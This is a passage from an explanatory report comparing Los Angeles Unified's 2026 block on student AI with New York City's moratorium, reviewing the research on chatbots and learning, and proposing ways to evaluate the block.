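The committee has three members: Gonez, Melvoin and Tanya Ortiz Franklin. It will recommend guardrails and procedures for students' future use of AI, though Dale said the board was also reevaluating how educators and schools use it. The committee will report to the board by the end of the 2026-27 school year. It can't change anything by itself, and its members would need at least one more vote for a majority of the full board. Schmerelson may have to recuse himself again because Google makes one of the main products at issue.

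Gonez told Dale before the first meeting that she wanted above all to protect students' health and development, but also to prepare them for the world after school. The second aim is in some tension with a permanent ban. Ortiz Franklin seemed more hopeful about AI than her colleagues, at least for adults. She said at the September meeting that she looked forward to tools that might, for example, help parents understand the district's budget.

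The district scheduled five more committee meetings after the one on 2 September, for 21 October, 9 December, 20 January, 3 March and 7 April. The September meeting was due to last two hours. If the others are similar, the committee will have about twelve hours in public to settle the questions that staff listed as open then. The last meeting is only a couple of months before the school year ends.

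The October meeting seems to have attracted little press coverage, and the committee hadn't announced any recommendations by early December. The main visible step came in mid-November, when the district announced that it would survey parents, students and staff about AI (Yu, 2026, *LAUSD wants to hear from parents*). The district had consulted the public before it imposed any screen-time limits, but this survey comes at least two months after the AI block.

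Google's new condition for using its search engine in schools could force the district to decide before the committee finishes. If the district has to respond before April, staff will again have to choose whether to decide an AI question themselves or take it to the board first.

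## How do the Los Angeles restrictions compare with New York City's?

New York City announced its own moratorium earlier on the day Los Angeles board members learned of their district's block. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, suspended student-facing generative AI for the 2026-27 school year in every grade from 2-K (the city's programme for two-year-olds) through eighth. The suspension covers nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

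Los Angeles restricts AI in more grades than New York, which gives its high schools some leeway. But New York's published rules are far more detailed, and they also cover AI features in software that schools already buy.

### What New York's moratorium covers

Through eighth grade, New York City's public schools may not use any software with student-facing generative AI. According to the district's policy page, the ban covers only generative AI, so a maths program that uses an older kind of AI to pick each student's next question from a fixed set would presumably be allowed, unless it also generated its own hints.

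New York City bans companion chatbots in every grade. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) described these as chatbots that offer students mental health or emotional support. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), a reading of the policy for the civic technology group BetaNYC, called this ban the widest and least discussed part of the policy. According to Hidalgo, the city also blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar services in every grade. If so, an eleventh-grader in New York has no more access to a general chatbot at school than one in Los Angeles.

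Whether New York City will disable Google's Gemini is less certain. Ailish Brady, the mayor's senior adviser for education, didn't answer directly when a reporter asked. But advocates left meetings with city officials expecting a shutdown, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

New York's exceptions are mostly for students who need technology to take part in lessons. Students with disabilities keep any assistive technology listed in their individualized education program or 504 plan, a separate document that sets out accommodations. The law requires the city to provide those tools regardless of its AI policy. Students learning English also keep the tools they need.

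Brady gave two examples in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). Students with severe cerebral palsy can type with eye-tracking software, and a city app called Hello! translates between students, teachers and parents. The first example doesn't help much with borderline cases, because eye-tracking isn't generative AI and Brady was explaining why those students could exceed the screen-time limits. Teachers who think a student needs another tool can raise it with their school's coordinator for education programs.

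Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages, provided the product has passed the city's privacy and security review. They can't use it to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide whether a student moves up a grade or graduates. Qualified staff must write special education documents and do any counselling themselves. Samuels said these rules hadn't changed since March.

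The screen-time guidance came with the AI policy. Students through second grade get no individual screen time in class. The city recommends at most 30 minutes a day in third to fifth grade and 45 minutes in sixth to eighth, and it sets no limit for high school. The guidance exempts assistive technology, tests, remote-learning days and centrally approved uses such as e-books, robotics and coding. Teachers can also show material to the whole class on a smart board.

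### What high school students can still use

Every high school student must take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, privacy and bias, and when to use AI for schoolwork. Students in career programmes, including career and technical education and courses that lead to professional certificates, can also use AI tools that the work requires, under a teacher's supervision. These students and those in the pilots take a longer AI course.

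The city approved five products for pilots. The table combines its September descriptions with the limits it announced.

| Product | What students do with it | Limit per student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Analyse texts and support claims with evidence in English classes | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in maths and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos chosen by the teacher | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
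| Playlab | Use apps built for particular assignments and check AI answers for bias | Two assignments per marking period |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design AI projects about problems in their community | One class period a week |

No more than 50,000 students can take part in the pilots, in at most five classes per high school and under a trained educator's supervision. The city says it will limit each student to one pilot. According to Chalkbeat, 50,000 is about 17% of high school students, so at least five in six will be outside the pilots. Unless those students take a career course or qualify for an exception, their only approved contact with AI at school will be 90 minutes of lessons a year.

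Mamdani told reporters that none of the five programs was a chatbot. But some of them include chatbots that help with reading, maths and grammar, according to *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026). Mamdani probably meant general-purpose chatbots, since he added that the pilots wouldn't bring ChatGPT or Claude into lessons.

Kelly Clancy, who founded the group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, called the pilots a "gift" to the technology industry. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, welcomed the policy but wanted the city to eventually let high schoolers use career-readiness tools for more than an hour a week.

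### AI inside software that schools already buy

New York City went further than Los Angeles on AI built into other products. Mamdani announced that more than 38 programs that schools had been allowed to use would either have their AI switched off or be dropped. Brady named two of the suppliers: Amira, a reading tutor used in 222 schools, and HMH, which publishes the most widely used of the city's three required reading programs. If a company can't switch off the AI, schools have to stop using the product.

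This approach can remove features that a web filter could block only by blocking the whole program. For example, a company can remove the chatbot from its reading program and keep the lessons.

But the city seems to have drawn up its list in a hurry. It didn't publish the names in September, and reporters spent more than a month asking for them, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). The list included common reading and maths programmes, student tests and a chatbot that the city's Education Department had built. Chalkbeat contacted the companies behind all 38 products, and several said they didn't use the kind of AI the city had prohibited and didn't know why they were on the list. HMH had already said in September that its elementary reading programme had no student-facing AI.

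Some of these companies may be right, and others may be using a narrower definition than the city's. By late October, a few had turned off their AI features and received permission to keep operating in schools.

The list is probably also incomplete. Samuels acknowledged in September that schools might have other AI tools, particularly as companies add features through software updates, and said vendors must tell the city when they add them. City officials admitted they had little hard data on how much AI the city's roughly 1,600 schools used. They had surveyed schools about it but declined to release the results.

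New York principals can buy cheaper software directly from a vendor, while larger purchases generally go through citywide contracts. The Education Department's technology, legal and contracts teams now also review any new request under $25,000. The standard review covers data privacy and security. It doesn't yet assess bias, equity or whether a product helps students learn, though the city has promised to build the capacity to do so.

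In March, New York City's vetting process applied only to AI tools that schools bought under contract, the Brooklyn Eagle reported, so free products were exempt. The city's current rules forbid schools and staff to accept free software that would otherwise cost money. They also require a review before any tool is used with a child, which should cover products that are free to everyone, if teachers know to request the review.

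### How New York got there

New York City has changed direction on classroom AI several times. In January 2023, weeks after Los Angeles did, it blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks, adding the chatbot to a restricted list that included Netflix, Roblox and YouTube. Then-chancellor David Banks reversed course in May 2023, writing that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked how the technology could help students and teachers, Education Week reported. The district later set up an AI policy office.

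For nearly three years after that, schools had no citywide policy on AI, and many wrote their own. The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, students in Queens were asking Gemini how to improve their essays and a program in Brooklyn was helping children pronounce words.

New York City released its first guidance on 24 March 2026 and invited comments until 8 May. The guidance sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green categories. Teachers could use AI for brainstorming and scheduling, for example, but not for grading or counselling. Almost all student use fell into the yellow category, which left the decision to individual teachers, as Mills Rodrigo noted. The March guidance did leave student use largely open, but Hidalgo's claim that it "restricted nothing" is too strong, because it limited how teachers could use AI.

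By the time the draft came out, more than 1,400 parents had called for a ban on AI in New York City's schools, Gothamist reported. In April, opponents rallied for a moratorium, and by the end of the month the city had postponed its plan for a high school focused on AI. The draft eventually drew nearly 6,500 comments.

Samuels admitted in May that "we missed the mark" and promised stricter rules for the youngest children, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). On 9 June, 29 of the 51 City Council members asked for a two-year moratorium. Their letter objected that the draft did too little to protect student data or involve parents and teachers, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026).

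Later that month, officials told the Council they would delay the final guidance, which they had planned to release in June. At the same hearing they struggled to say how many schools used products with AI, or which ones. Schools make most of these purchases themselves, and the city doesn't always track them.

In early July, Samuels asked principals to stop buying educational software until the guidance was ready, except software for legally required services or for opening schools. The pause caused trouble because many schools have to renew their programs every year, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026). One Manhattan principal said the school had already set its budget and chosen its programs for the autumn. The city lifted the pause when it announced the moratorium on 2 September, eight days before classes began.

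The final policy lasts one year, half as long as the moratorium's supporters wanted. When asked why, Mamdani said the city would evaluate the results and could extend the policy. The AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of parents, teachers and students, called it a "step in the right direction" but objected to the high school pilots. It also hoped the city would decide the longer-term policy through a democratic process.

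Parents in New York could therefore comment on a draft, an opportunity Los Angeles never offered for its AI block. But the draft they commented on was much looser than the final policy. Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, complained to Klein that the city had promised parents a voice but gave them a finished policy "after the fact".

### The two policies side by side

| | Los Angeles | New York City |
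|---|---|---|
| Grades | All | 2-K to 8th, with tight limits in 9th to 12th |
| Students covered | About 378,000 | Nearly 600,000 under the moratorium, plus roughly 300,000 high school students under the limits |
| Devices and software | AI tools on district devices; the filter can also apply to district accounts on personal computers | School software with student-facing generative AI, including features inside products the city already buys |
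| Exemptions | None published | Assistive technology, tools for English learners, career courses |
| Teachers | May use AI | May use AI for planning and messages, but not for grading or decisions about students |
| High school use | None on district devices | Five pilots for up to 50,000 students, and career courses |
| AI lessons | None announced with the block | Two 45-minute lessons a year in high school |
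| Screen time | No devices through 1st grade; limits from 2nd to 12th, with the last starting in January 2027 | No individual devices through 2nd grade; recommended limits from 3rd to 8th; no limit in high school |
| Who decided | Senior staff, without a board vote | Mayor and chancellor |
| How they announced it | Staff told a board committee | Press conference and written policy |
| Duration | 2026-27, or until further notice | 2026-27, with a possible extension |
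| Next step | Committee recommendations by the end of the school year | Advisory group's report in April 2027 |

### Which policy is stricter?

New York's generative AI moratorium covers more students than any other in the country, and Mamdani called it the broadest. But Los Angeles blocked AI for all its students, and its block had probably been in place for about three weeks when he spoke.

Los Angeles is stricter than New York with high school students, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. Most New York high schoolers won't be in a pilot, and those who are will spend less than an hour a week on it. Career courses may matter more, since New York hasn't published a limit on how many students can use AI in them or for how long.

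New York's moratorium probably changed more for younger children than Los Angeles's block did. Los Angeles had barred children under 13 from AI tools since 2023, so its block added little before eighth grade, where New York's moratorium ends. The block mainly affected teenagers, who lost tools they could previously use with permission, while younger children in New York lost AI features that had come with their reading and maths software.

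New York's rules for software are also stricter, at least as written. Los Angeles said its block covers all generative AI tools, but it hasn't published a list of products or told vendors to switch off particular features. The school board did order a review of all its classroom technology contracts in April, before the AI block.

Los Angeles has the advantage in enforcement. Its filter blocks chatbots whether or not a teacher is watching, including on district laptops at home. New York officials described no clear way to make schools comply, and Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the rules. Michael Mulgrew, the president of the city's teachers' union, worried that teachers would have to work out for themselves whether their software was allowed, and he wanted the city to "start at the source".

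The screen-time policies are harder to rank:

- Second-graders get no individual screen time in New York and 20 minutes a day in Los Angeles.
- Third-graders get 30 minutes in New York and 20 in Los Angeles.
- Fourth- and fifth-graders get 30 minutes in both.
- Middle schoolers get 225 minutes a week in New York and will get 360 in Los Angeles.

New York's lower figure for middle school is only a recommendation, and it exempts learning outside school, while Los Angeles counts homework. Clancy said that New York children past second grade had "only easily ignored recommendations". Los Angeles also sets limits for high school, and New York does not.

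Neither city can do much about AI on a student's own phone. New York tells schools to treat undisclosed AI use as plagiarism, with consequences ranging from a meeting with parents to suspension. Samuels promised to work with schools on clearer ways to detect undisclosed use. But some teachers told Gould that cheating with AI was hard to prove and that the city's rules on punishment weren't clear enough.

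On balance, New York has the better written policy, but the Los Angeles policy is harder for students to get around. A parent in New York can look up whether a child's assistive technology is exempt and whether a teacher may grade an essay with AI. In Los Angeles, a parent has to ask the district about assistive technology, and nothing the district has published about the block says whether teachers may grade with AI.

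### A seventh-grader and an eleventh-grader

Suppose a seventh-grader uses a reading program with an AI tutor that answers questions about each story.

In New York, the school can keep the program only if the company switches off the tutor. Los Angeles has the wider ban, but the program may well load there with the tutor still working, because the filter may class it as educational software.

If the student has dyslexia and an education program that includes an AI read-aloud tool, New York's rules clearly protect it, while Los Angeles hasn't published an exemption. Neither student would get a required AI lesson. (Gale Brewer, a New York council member, praised "age-appropriate AI literacy in K–8" in the city's own announcement, but the policy requires lessons only in high school.)

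An eleventh-grader who wants help with an English essay is not allowed to use ChatGPT on school devices in Los Angeles or, according to Hidalgo, at school in New York.

The New York student's English class can also use Quill for 15 minutes a week if the school has applied for the pilot and the city has chosen that school. This adds up to nine hours of practice in close reading and using evidence over a 36-week school year. The student couldn't also use Edia in maths, because of the limit of one pilot each. A career course in computer science might allow other AI tools under a teacher's supervision.

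At least under the published rules, eleventh-graders in Los Angeles cannot use AI on district devices. The old rules gave them fairly broad access, without New York's caps of 15 or 20 minutes a week.

### What has changed since September

New York doesn't appear to have changed the grades the moratorium covers or its exceptions by early December. The main developments were that the product list came out in October and the city cleared a few products whose makers had switched off the AI.

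The city's policy page still listed the same five pilots in late November. It described the weekly minutes as examples of expected use, though in September the city had presented most of them as maximums. For Playlab, it listed 45 minutes a week and two assignments a term. The change from maximums to examples may only be looser wording, because Mamdani had said in September that no pilot would take more than 45 minutes a week.

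Progress on evaluation is less clear. Samuels promised in September that the city would build in "real monitoring" from the first day. According to the policy page in late November, the city was still developing a "limited evaluation plan." The page didn't list the participating schools or the number of students enrolled.

The city was also still forming its Technology in Schools Coalition, the group of students, parents, teachers, officials and experts that will judge the moratorium and the pilots. The coalition is due to recommend rules for future years in April 2027, so it may have only a few months of pilot results by then.

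## What are the arguments for and against the block, and what evidence supports them?

Los Angeles has no pilots like New York's, so its AI committee will have to rely mostly on research from elsewhere. That research is reasonably good on whether chatbots help or harm learning, but much weaker on privacy, fairness and how many students just switch to their phones.

### Whether students skip the thinking

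The main argument for the block is that a chatbot lets students hand in an assignment without doing the thinking it was meant to require. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, co-wrote a January 2026 report that puts this at the top of its list of risks. When AI tells children the answer, she said, "they are not thinking for themselves", according to GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026). She and her co-authors compared the possible result to the mental decline of old age. That comparison goes well beyond the experiments described here, none of which followed children for years.

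*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this question, conducted with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the students practised problems and then sat an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their notes and textbook, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a version of that chatbot that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answer.

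Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better in practice than those with only textbooks, but 17% worse on the exam. Students with the hint-giving version scored 127% better than the textbook group in practice, but about the same on the exam. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) credits the hint-giving version with better retention, which is true only in comparison with the ordinary chatbot.

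This all happened in class with a teacher in the room, and Los Angeles's old rule likewise relied on teachers to direct any use of AI. Supervision alone doesn't seem to be enough if the tool gives away answers. However, the exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment can't show what students remembered a month later. The researchers used GPT-4, a 2023 model. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which probably makes copying from them more tempting.

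Common Sense Media also cites *Faster completion, less learning* (Rismanchian et al., 2026), which reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained.

The evidence on essay writing comes mainly from adults. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people aged 18 to 39 from Boston-area universities while they wrote. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions, and most couldn't accurately quote the essay they had just finished. The sample is small, and a ninth-grader still learning to write essays may react differently from a graduate student who already knows how.

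How often do teenagers use AI in the harmful way? Common Sense Media's survey, which the research organisation NORC ran in April and May 2026, covered 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17. Seven in ten used AI for schoolwork. Among those users:

- 25% sometimes took an answer and used it as it was.
- 31% took an answer and rewrote it to sound like themselves.
- 35% took an answer and then fixed or improved it.
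- 77% used AI for help without a direct answer, for example to brainstorm or to check finished work.

The groups overlap, so the same student may check one assignment and copy the next. Students may also understate how much they copy. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, nearly 60% of teens thought students at their school cheated with chatbots at least somewhat often, according to The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). But that figure measures what teens believe about one another, and a few conspicuous cheaters could raise it.

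Some students want a ban. *Students say AI use is rampant in the classroom* (Raphael, 2026) reports that a group in neighbouring Long Beach, a separate district, has been performing skits and surveying classmates to press for one. LAist found students in Los Angeles Unified divided.

### When AI helps students learn

Supporters of AI in schools reply that the harm comes from badly designed tools, and several trials bear them out, at least in part.

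*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial run for the World Bank in Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then built on GPT-4, in after-school English sessions for six weeks, with teachers guiding them. They finished 0.23 standard deviations ahead of the control group in English, a good result for six weeks and enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. But the control group got no extra sessions, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of more time on English with a teacher. Many of these students also had far fewer alternatives to the chatbot than a student in Los Angeles has.

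Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British maths tutoring company, tested a more closely supervised arrangement in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial included 165 students at five British secondary schools. An AI model drafted messages in an online tutoring chat, and a human tutor checked each one before the student saw it. The tutors approved about three quarters of the drafts with almost no changes. Students who got these messages solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students whose tutors wrote everything themselves. The result is promising, but the trial was small and was run by the companies that make the products.

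*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang et al., 2024) had a larger sample of 900 tutors and 1,800 American students. The AI gave suggested questions and hints only to the tutor. Students whose tutors had the AI were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and students of the lowest-rated tutors were 9 points more likely.

These trials are consistent with a review of AI tutoring research by two Stanford groups, the National Student Support Accelerator and the AI Hub for Education. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* reports that the review found the strongest results where AI supported human tutors, and much less convincing results for AI tutoring on its own. Engagement was a particular problem. In two randomised trials, 40% to 47% of students never opened the AI platform, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week, which would be at most about three hours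 over a school year.

The most impressive figures come from a study of 194 Harvard physics students, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025). Students learned more than twice as much from a lesson with an AI tutor as from a well-taught class, and in less time. But the instructors had built the tutor around their own worked solutions, and Harvard students are highly motivated. The results are not a good guide to how seventh-graders would do, since many schoolchildren in the Stanford review never logged in.

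Los Angeles still allows the best-supported use of AI, which is helping adults teach. The block removes general chatbots, the source of the clearest harm, from district devices. But it also removes carefully designed AI tutors, for which the evidence is mixed but not bad. Losing the tutors probably matters little for now. Common Sense Media found that only 14% of teens who used AI for schoolwork used a tutor such as Khanmigo, while 68% used general tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Still, a rule that distinguished these tutors from general chatbots would fit the evidence better.

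### Unproven and unsafe products

The campaigners behind the block also argue that schools shouldn't use products on children until someone has shown that the products are safe and effective.

The American Psychological Association (APA) partly supports them. The day after the Los Angeles announcement, a panel of its psychologists released a report on education technology with ten recommendations for families, schools, lawmakers and companies. The panel's central point is that engagement isn't learning. "The real test of learning happens after the app is closed," it wrote, as Langreo (2026) reported in *Students’ Tech Engagement Doesn’t Equal Learning, Psychologists Warn*. Evidence that students enjoyed an app, spent hours on it and finished every level doesn't show that they learned anything. The psychologists also found that AI can raise a student's score while reducing what the student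 learns, as happened with the ordinary chatbot in Turkey.

But the panel rejected outright bans and arbitrary time limits. Nicole Barnes, its lead author, said districts find it easier to ban technology than to do "the harder work of actually vetting" it, according to Chalkbeat's *American Psychological Association calls for higher ed tech standards, not screen bans* (2026). She said some tools have a proven record, including ones that make lessons accessible to students with disabilities and English learners. She advised schools to look for independent evaluations instead of vendor-funded studies. By that standard, the LearnLM result should count for less.

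Barnes was still somewhat sympathetic to the Los Angeles block. She told Oliveira, in *New York and Los Angeles Ban Student-Facing AI (For Now)*, that she saw both cities' policies as a pause, and that schools didn't have to let the market "set the speed of childhood". Her two positions are consistent if the district uses the pause to vet products, but so far it doesn't appear to have announced tests of particular AI tools.

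The safety concerns include "Pippigate", parents' name for an incident with AI-generated images at one of the district's elementary schools. LAist reported that the incident raised doubts about the district's use of one AI product. California's education department issued revised AI guidelines a few weeks later, and critics wondered whether the guidelines would have prevented the incident. If elementary students were using the tool themselves, the district's ban for under-13s had already failed in at least one classroom, which supports using a filter rather than a written policy.

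Yvette Renteria, chief program officer at Common Sense Media, supports a pause for now. Her organisation spent months testing the main chatbots with simulated teenage users and hadn't found one valuable for children and learning, according to EdSurge's *Does an AI Pause Protect Students, or Leave Some Behind?* (2026). Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, hoped the moratoriums would lead to ideas for safe school products. "Right now, we're just not even close," she told Klein. But Jones preferred rules set by schools or communities to a single mandate for a district as large and varied as Los Angeles.

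Jaime Casap, a former Google executive, counters in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* that once "AI" becomes the enemy, districts will throw out effective tools along with the chatbots. He cites New Mexico, where an AI program from Amira listens to young children read aloud and flags signs of dyslexia. It flagged 16.7% of first-graders, close to national estimates. The previous test had flagged 45%, often children whose first language wasn't English.

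Casap's worry about overreach is reasonable. He treats Amira as outside New York's moratorium, but it was one of the suppliers that city officials named. His evidence is weaker than he suggests. A program that flagged one child in six at random would also match the national rate, so he would need to show that Amira flags the right children. He also compares the opposition to the rejection of vaccines, but the settled science he cites is about teaching phonics, not whether this software works.

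### What happens to student data

Generative AI depends on data, and students type in essays, personal problems and sometimes their friends' names. Jones called this a red flag for privacy. The Star's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks* (2026) reports that parents in more than a dozen states had similar worries about school software in general, and that some pointed to well-known companies that had faced complaints over weak security and the collection of sensitive data. Casap reported that two New Mexico districts paused the Amira program because parents feared the company was using recordings of children's voices to train its products.

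The block stops students from sending this data to AI companies from district laptops. The district still collects data, though, because the filter keeps its own logs and the older reading and maths programs still run.

The block could make privacy worse for some students. Under the old rules, the district could refuse to approve products with poor privacy protections. A student who switches to a personal chatbot account accepts the company's consumer terms, which the district has no say in. The size of this effect depends on how many students switch.

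### Whether teenagers need practice

Much of the case against the block concerns older students, who will encounter AI at work or university within a year or two. New York's chancellor, Kamar Samuels, gave this as a reason to let high schoolers use some AI, saying the city had to prepare them "carefully and deliberately", according to Education Week. Renteria supports the pause, but she compares bans to abstinence-only sex education and thinks schools should teach students about AI during it.

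Schools weren't teaching students much about using AI before the moratoriums. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44% of teens said a teacher had discussed when to use AI for schoolwork and when not to, and only 26% said a teacher had discussed how to tell whether its information was accurate. More than a third didn't understand their school's rules. These figures are national, but if Los Angeles was similar, the block mainly took away access to AI, because students were getting few lessons about it.

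Students can also learn a fair amount about AI without using a chatbot. A teacher can hand out a chatbot's essay containing three invented facts and ask the class to find them. Dan Clark, who teaches middle school in St. Louis, told Oliveira that his students asked why the school had turned off AI summaries in web searches, which led to a useful discussion. He also warned that a ban nobody talks about is a "Band-Aid on a much bigger problem". Los Angeles, unlike New York, announced no AI lessons with its restrictions.

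None of the trials above tested whether using chatbots in school makes someone better at using them later. Practice probably helps somewhat, as with most skills. But the products change so quickly that knowing a subject well enough to spot a wrong answer is probably more useful than practice with this year's interface. Teenagers seem to agree. When Common Sense Media asked them to pick the three skills that would matter most as adults, 21% chose using AI effectively and 50% chose fact-checking and critical thinking.

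The argument is strongest for twelfth-graders, because anyone graduating in 2027 will leave before the district can act on the committee's advice. Neither Blume nor Dale quoted a board member raising this objection at the September meeting. Nick Melvoin expressed discomfort, but about the lack of a board vote.

### Students who have no device of their own

Under the block, students whose only computer belongs to the district lose AI on that computer altogether, while students with their own laptop and a paid chatbot subscription at home lose very little. This could affect many students, because most in the district come from low-income families. Lending devices to take home, the district's usual answer to unequal access, doesn't help because the filter still applies when the laptop is used at home.

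Casap grew up on welfare in New York with a mother from Argentina and learned English at school. He argues that before AI, the school system quietly sorted children like him by teachers' impressions.

The usual reply is that many students without a laptop still have a phone, and free chatbots work on phones. Phones narrow the gap but don't close it, because drafting an essay on a small screen is tedious and paid chatbots are better than free ones.

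A better reply is that access is an advantage only if the tool helps. If ordinary chatbots lower exam scores, as they did in Turkey, then students who can't open one at home may learn more than classmates who can. But homework done with AI may well earn higher marks, which teenagers need when they apply to university, so the block could hurt poorer students' transcripts even if they learn more. Having students do more work by hand in class would reduce that unfairness, whether or not the district keeps the block.

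Students with disabilities have a stronger case for access to AI. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44% of teens with a formal plan for extra support had adjusted an AI tool to their learning needs, such as note-taking or narration, compared with 34% of those without a plan. Only a couple of hundred respondents had such plans, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the need is real, and Common Sense Media warns that blanket bans could cut these students off from the tools, even though it supports a pause. Los Angeles could easily fix this by publishing an exemption, as New York did.

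### Phones and personal accounts

Critics of the block most often cite data showing that many teens get around school blocks by using personal devices. Of the teens who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had run into a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those had used a personal device instead. In *AI in education*, Common Sense Media calls this a "cat-and-mouse game" that leaves students with less support from adults.

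The figure supports both sides. By their own account, 59% switched and about 41% didn't, and stopping two students in five would be a decent result for a measure that costs the district little. But multiplying the two percentages implies that about a quarter of teens who used AI for schoolwork had got around a school block.

The survey can't establish how well a block works. Only about 290 teens answered the question, so the true figure could easily be 8 points higher or lower. They said only whether they had switched, so a student who did so once counts the same as one who does it every night. Students who use AI a lot are also more likely to run into a block and to get around it. And most of the blocks were presumably narrower than the one in Los Angeles, which still applies when students take their laptops home.

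The block probably protects classwork fairly well but homework poorly. The district's phone ban leaves students few ways to reach a chatbot in class, but at home they can use their phones. Teachers who want to know what a student can do can give more weight to work done in class.

Clark expects students to find ways around any restriction, and districts have given up on blocks before. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed Los Angeles and New York in blocking ChatGPT in early 2023, Mills Rodrigo noted, but Los Angeles and New York softened their blocks within months. Kelly Clancy, the New York campaigner, told Klein that it was "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try because AI is everywhere. She is right that a rule can be worth having even when some people break it. But the more students switch to using AI on their phones, the less of that use schools can supervise and the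 less the block helps learning.

### The federal government's advice

Kirsten Baesler, the US Department of Education's assistant secretary for elementary and secondary education, wrote in a department letter of 20 August 2026 that the debate shouldn't be a choice "between technology and no technology", according to *It's About Quality Tech Use, Not Screen Time* (Klein, 2026). She asked schools to judge a product by whether students learn more with it, as well as by how long they use it.

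Baesler also suggested contracts that tie part of a vendor's payment to results, and asked companies to publish outside evaluations and admit their products' limits. According to *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (Ellerson Ng, 2026), the department listed five questions for schools to ask about any tool, starting with what learning problem it solves. The guidance isn't binding.

Her argument, like Richard Culatta's in April, counts more against the district's screen-time limits than against the AI block. Jing Lei, an education technology professor at Syracuse University, was also sceptical of counting minutes. Even 20 minutes can be "20 minutes too many" if nobody has designed them to support learning, Lei said, according to Syracuse University's *Jing Lei Discusses AI Ban with Los Angeles Times* (2026). The AI block at least targets a kind of product, but it also fails Baesler's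 test because it covers every product of that kind, good or bad.

The federal government has been inconsistent. President Trump signed an order in 2025 to spread AI through schools, but in May 2026 the Surgeon General's office recommended less screen time and an end to programmes that give every student a device. A district could therefore cite federal support for either expanding or limiting classroom technology. Jean Claude Brizard, a former Chicago superintendent who now runs the nonprofit Digital Promise, said Baesler's letter would have given him "some leverage" against parents and politicians demanding limits.

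### How to tell whether the block works

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the block's effects by early December 2026. The effects are hard to measure partly because the block had been running for about a semester at most, but mainly because the district switched off AI for every student at once, leaving no comparison group.

If the district kept its filter's logs from 2025-26, it could start by working out how many students used AI on its laptops before the block, in which grades and schools, and what they do with the time now. The logs could also show how often students still try to open blocked sites. They don't cover phones, so the district would also need an anonymous survey, ideally with questions about how often students use AI for homework and not only whether they do. The survey it announced in November could have included such questions, but without a survey from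 before the block, it would be hard to tell what had changed.

Learning is harder to measure than AI use. Grades are an inadequate measure because AI can raise them without raising knowledge. It would work better to follow Barnes's advice to Chalkbeat and ask students to explain the idea or solve a new problem after closing the app. The district could give short paper tests of this kind in a sample of classes.

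It would also need a comparison group. Independent charter schools in the same neighbourhoods are one option, since the block presumably doesn't reach them, but they set their own AI rules and families choose them for many reasons. Long Beach is another option. Chicago, Miami-Dade and Clark County in Nevada, the other three of the country's five largest districts, have been more open to classroom AI, as Oliveira noted, but they differ from Los Angeles in many other ways. The screen-time limits would also complicate any comparison. They reach middle and high schools in January 2027, so a change in spring test scores could come from either policy.

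The best chance to measure the effect will come if the district decides to lift the block. If the committee recommends approved AI tutors for high schools, the district could introduce them in a randomly chosen half of its high schools and in the rest a year later. It could give both groups the same paper tests and know within a year whether the tutors helped, while the schools that waited would lose only one more year of access. It could also assign a general chatbot and a hint-giving tutor to separate groups, as Bastani and colleagues did, and check whether students log in at all. This would take some planning before the committee's last scheduled meeting in April, but it would cost far less than buying a product for the whole district and then finding out whether it works.

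## What happened to the plan to give every student an iPad?

In 2013 Los Angeles Unified set out to buy an iPad for every student and teacher. Its evaluators started work only after the first 47 schools had received their iPads. The district stopped buying them after about 120,000. Superintendent John Deasy resigned under pressure, partly because of the plan, and federal investigators examined the contract for more than two years without charging anyone.

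### Why Deasy wanted the iPads

Deasy announced in autumn 2012 that every student would get a tablet. "This is a civil rights issue," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. attorney won’t file charges* (2017). He wanted poor children to have tools that only rich children had.

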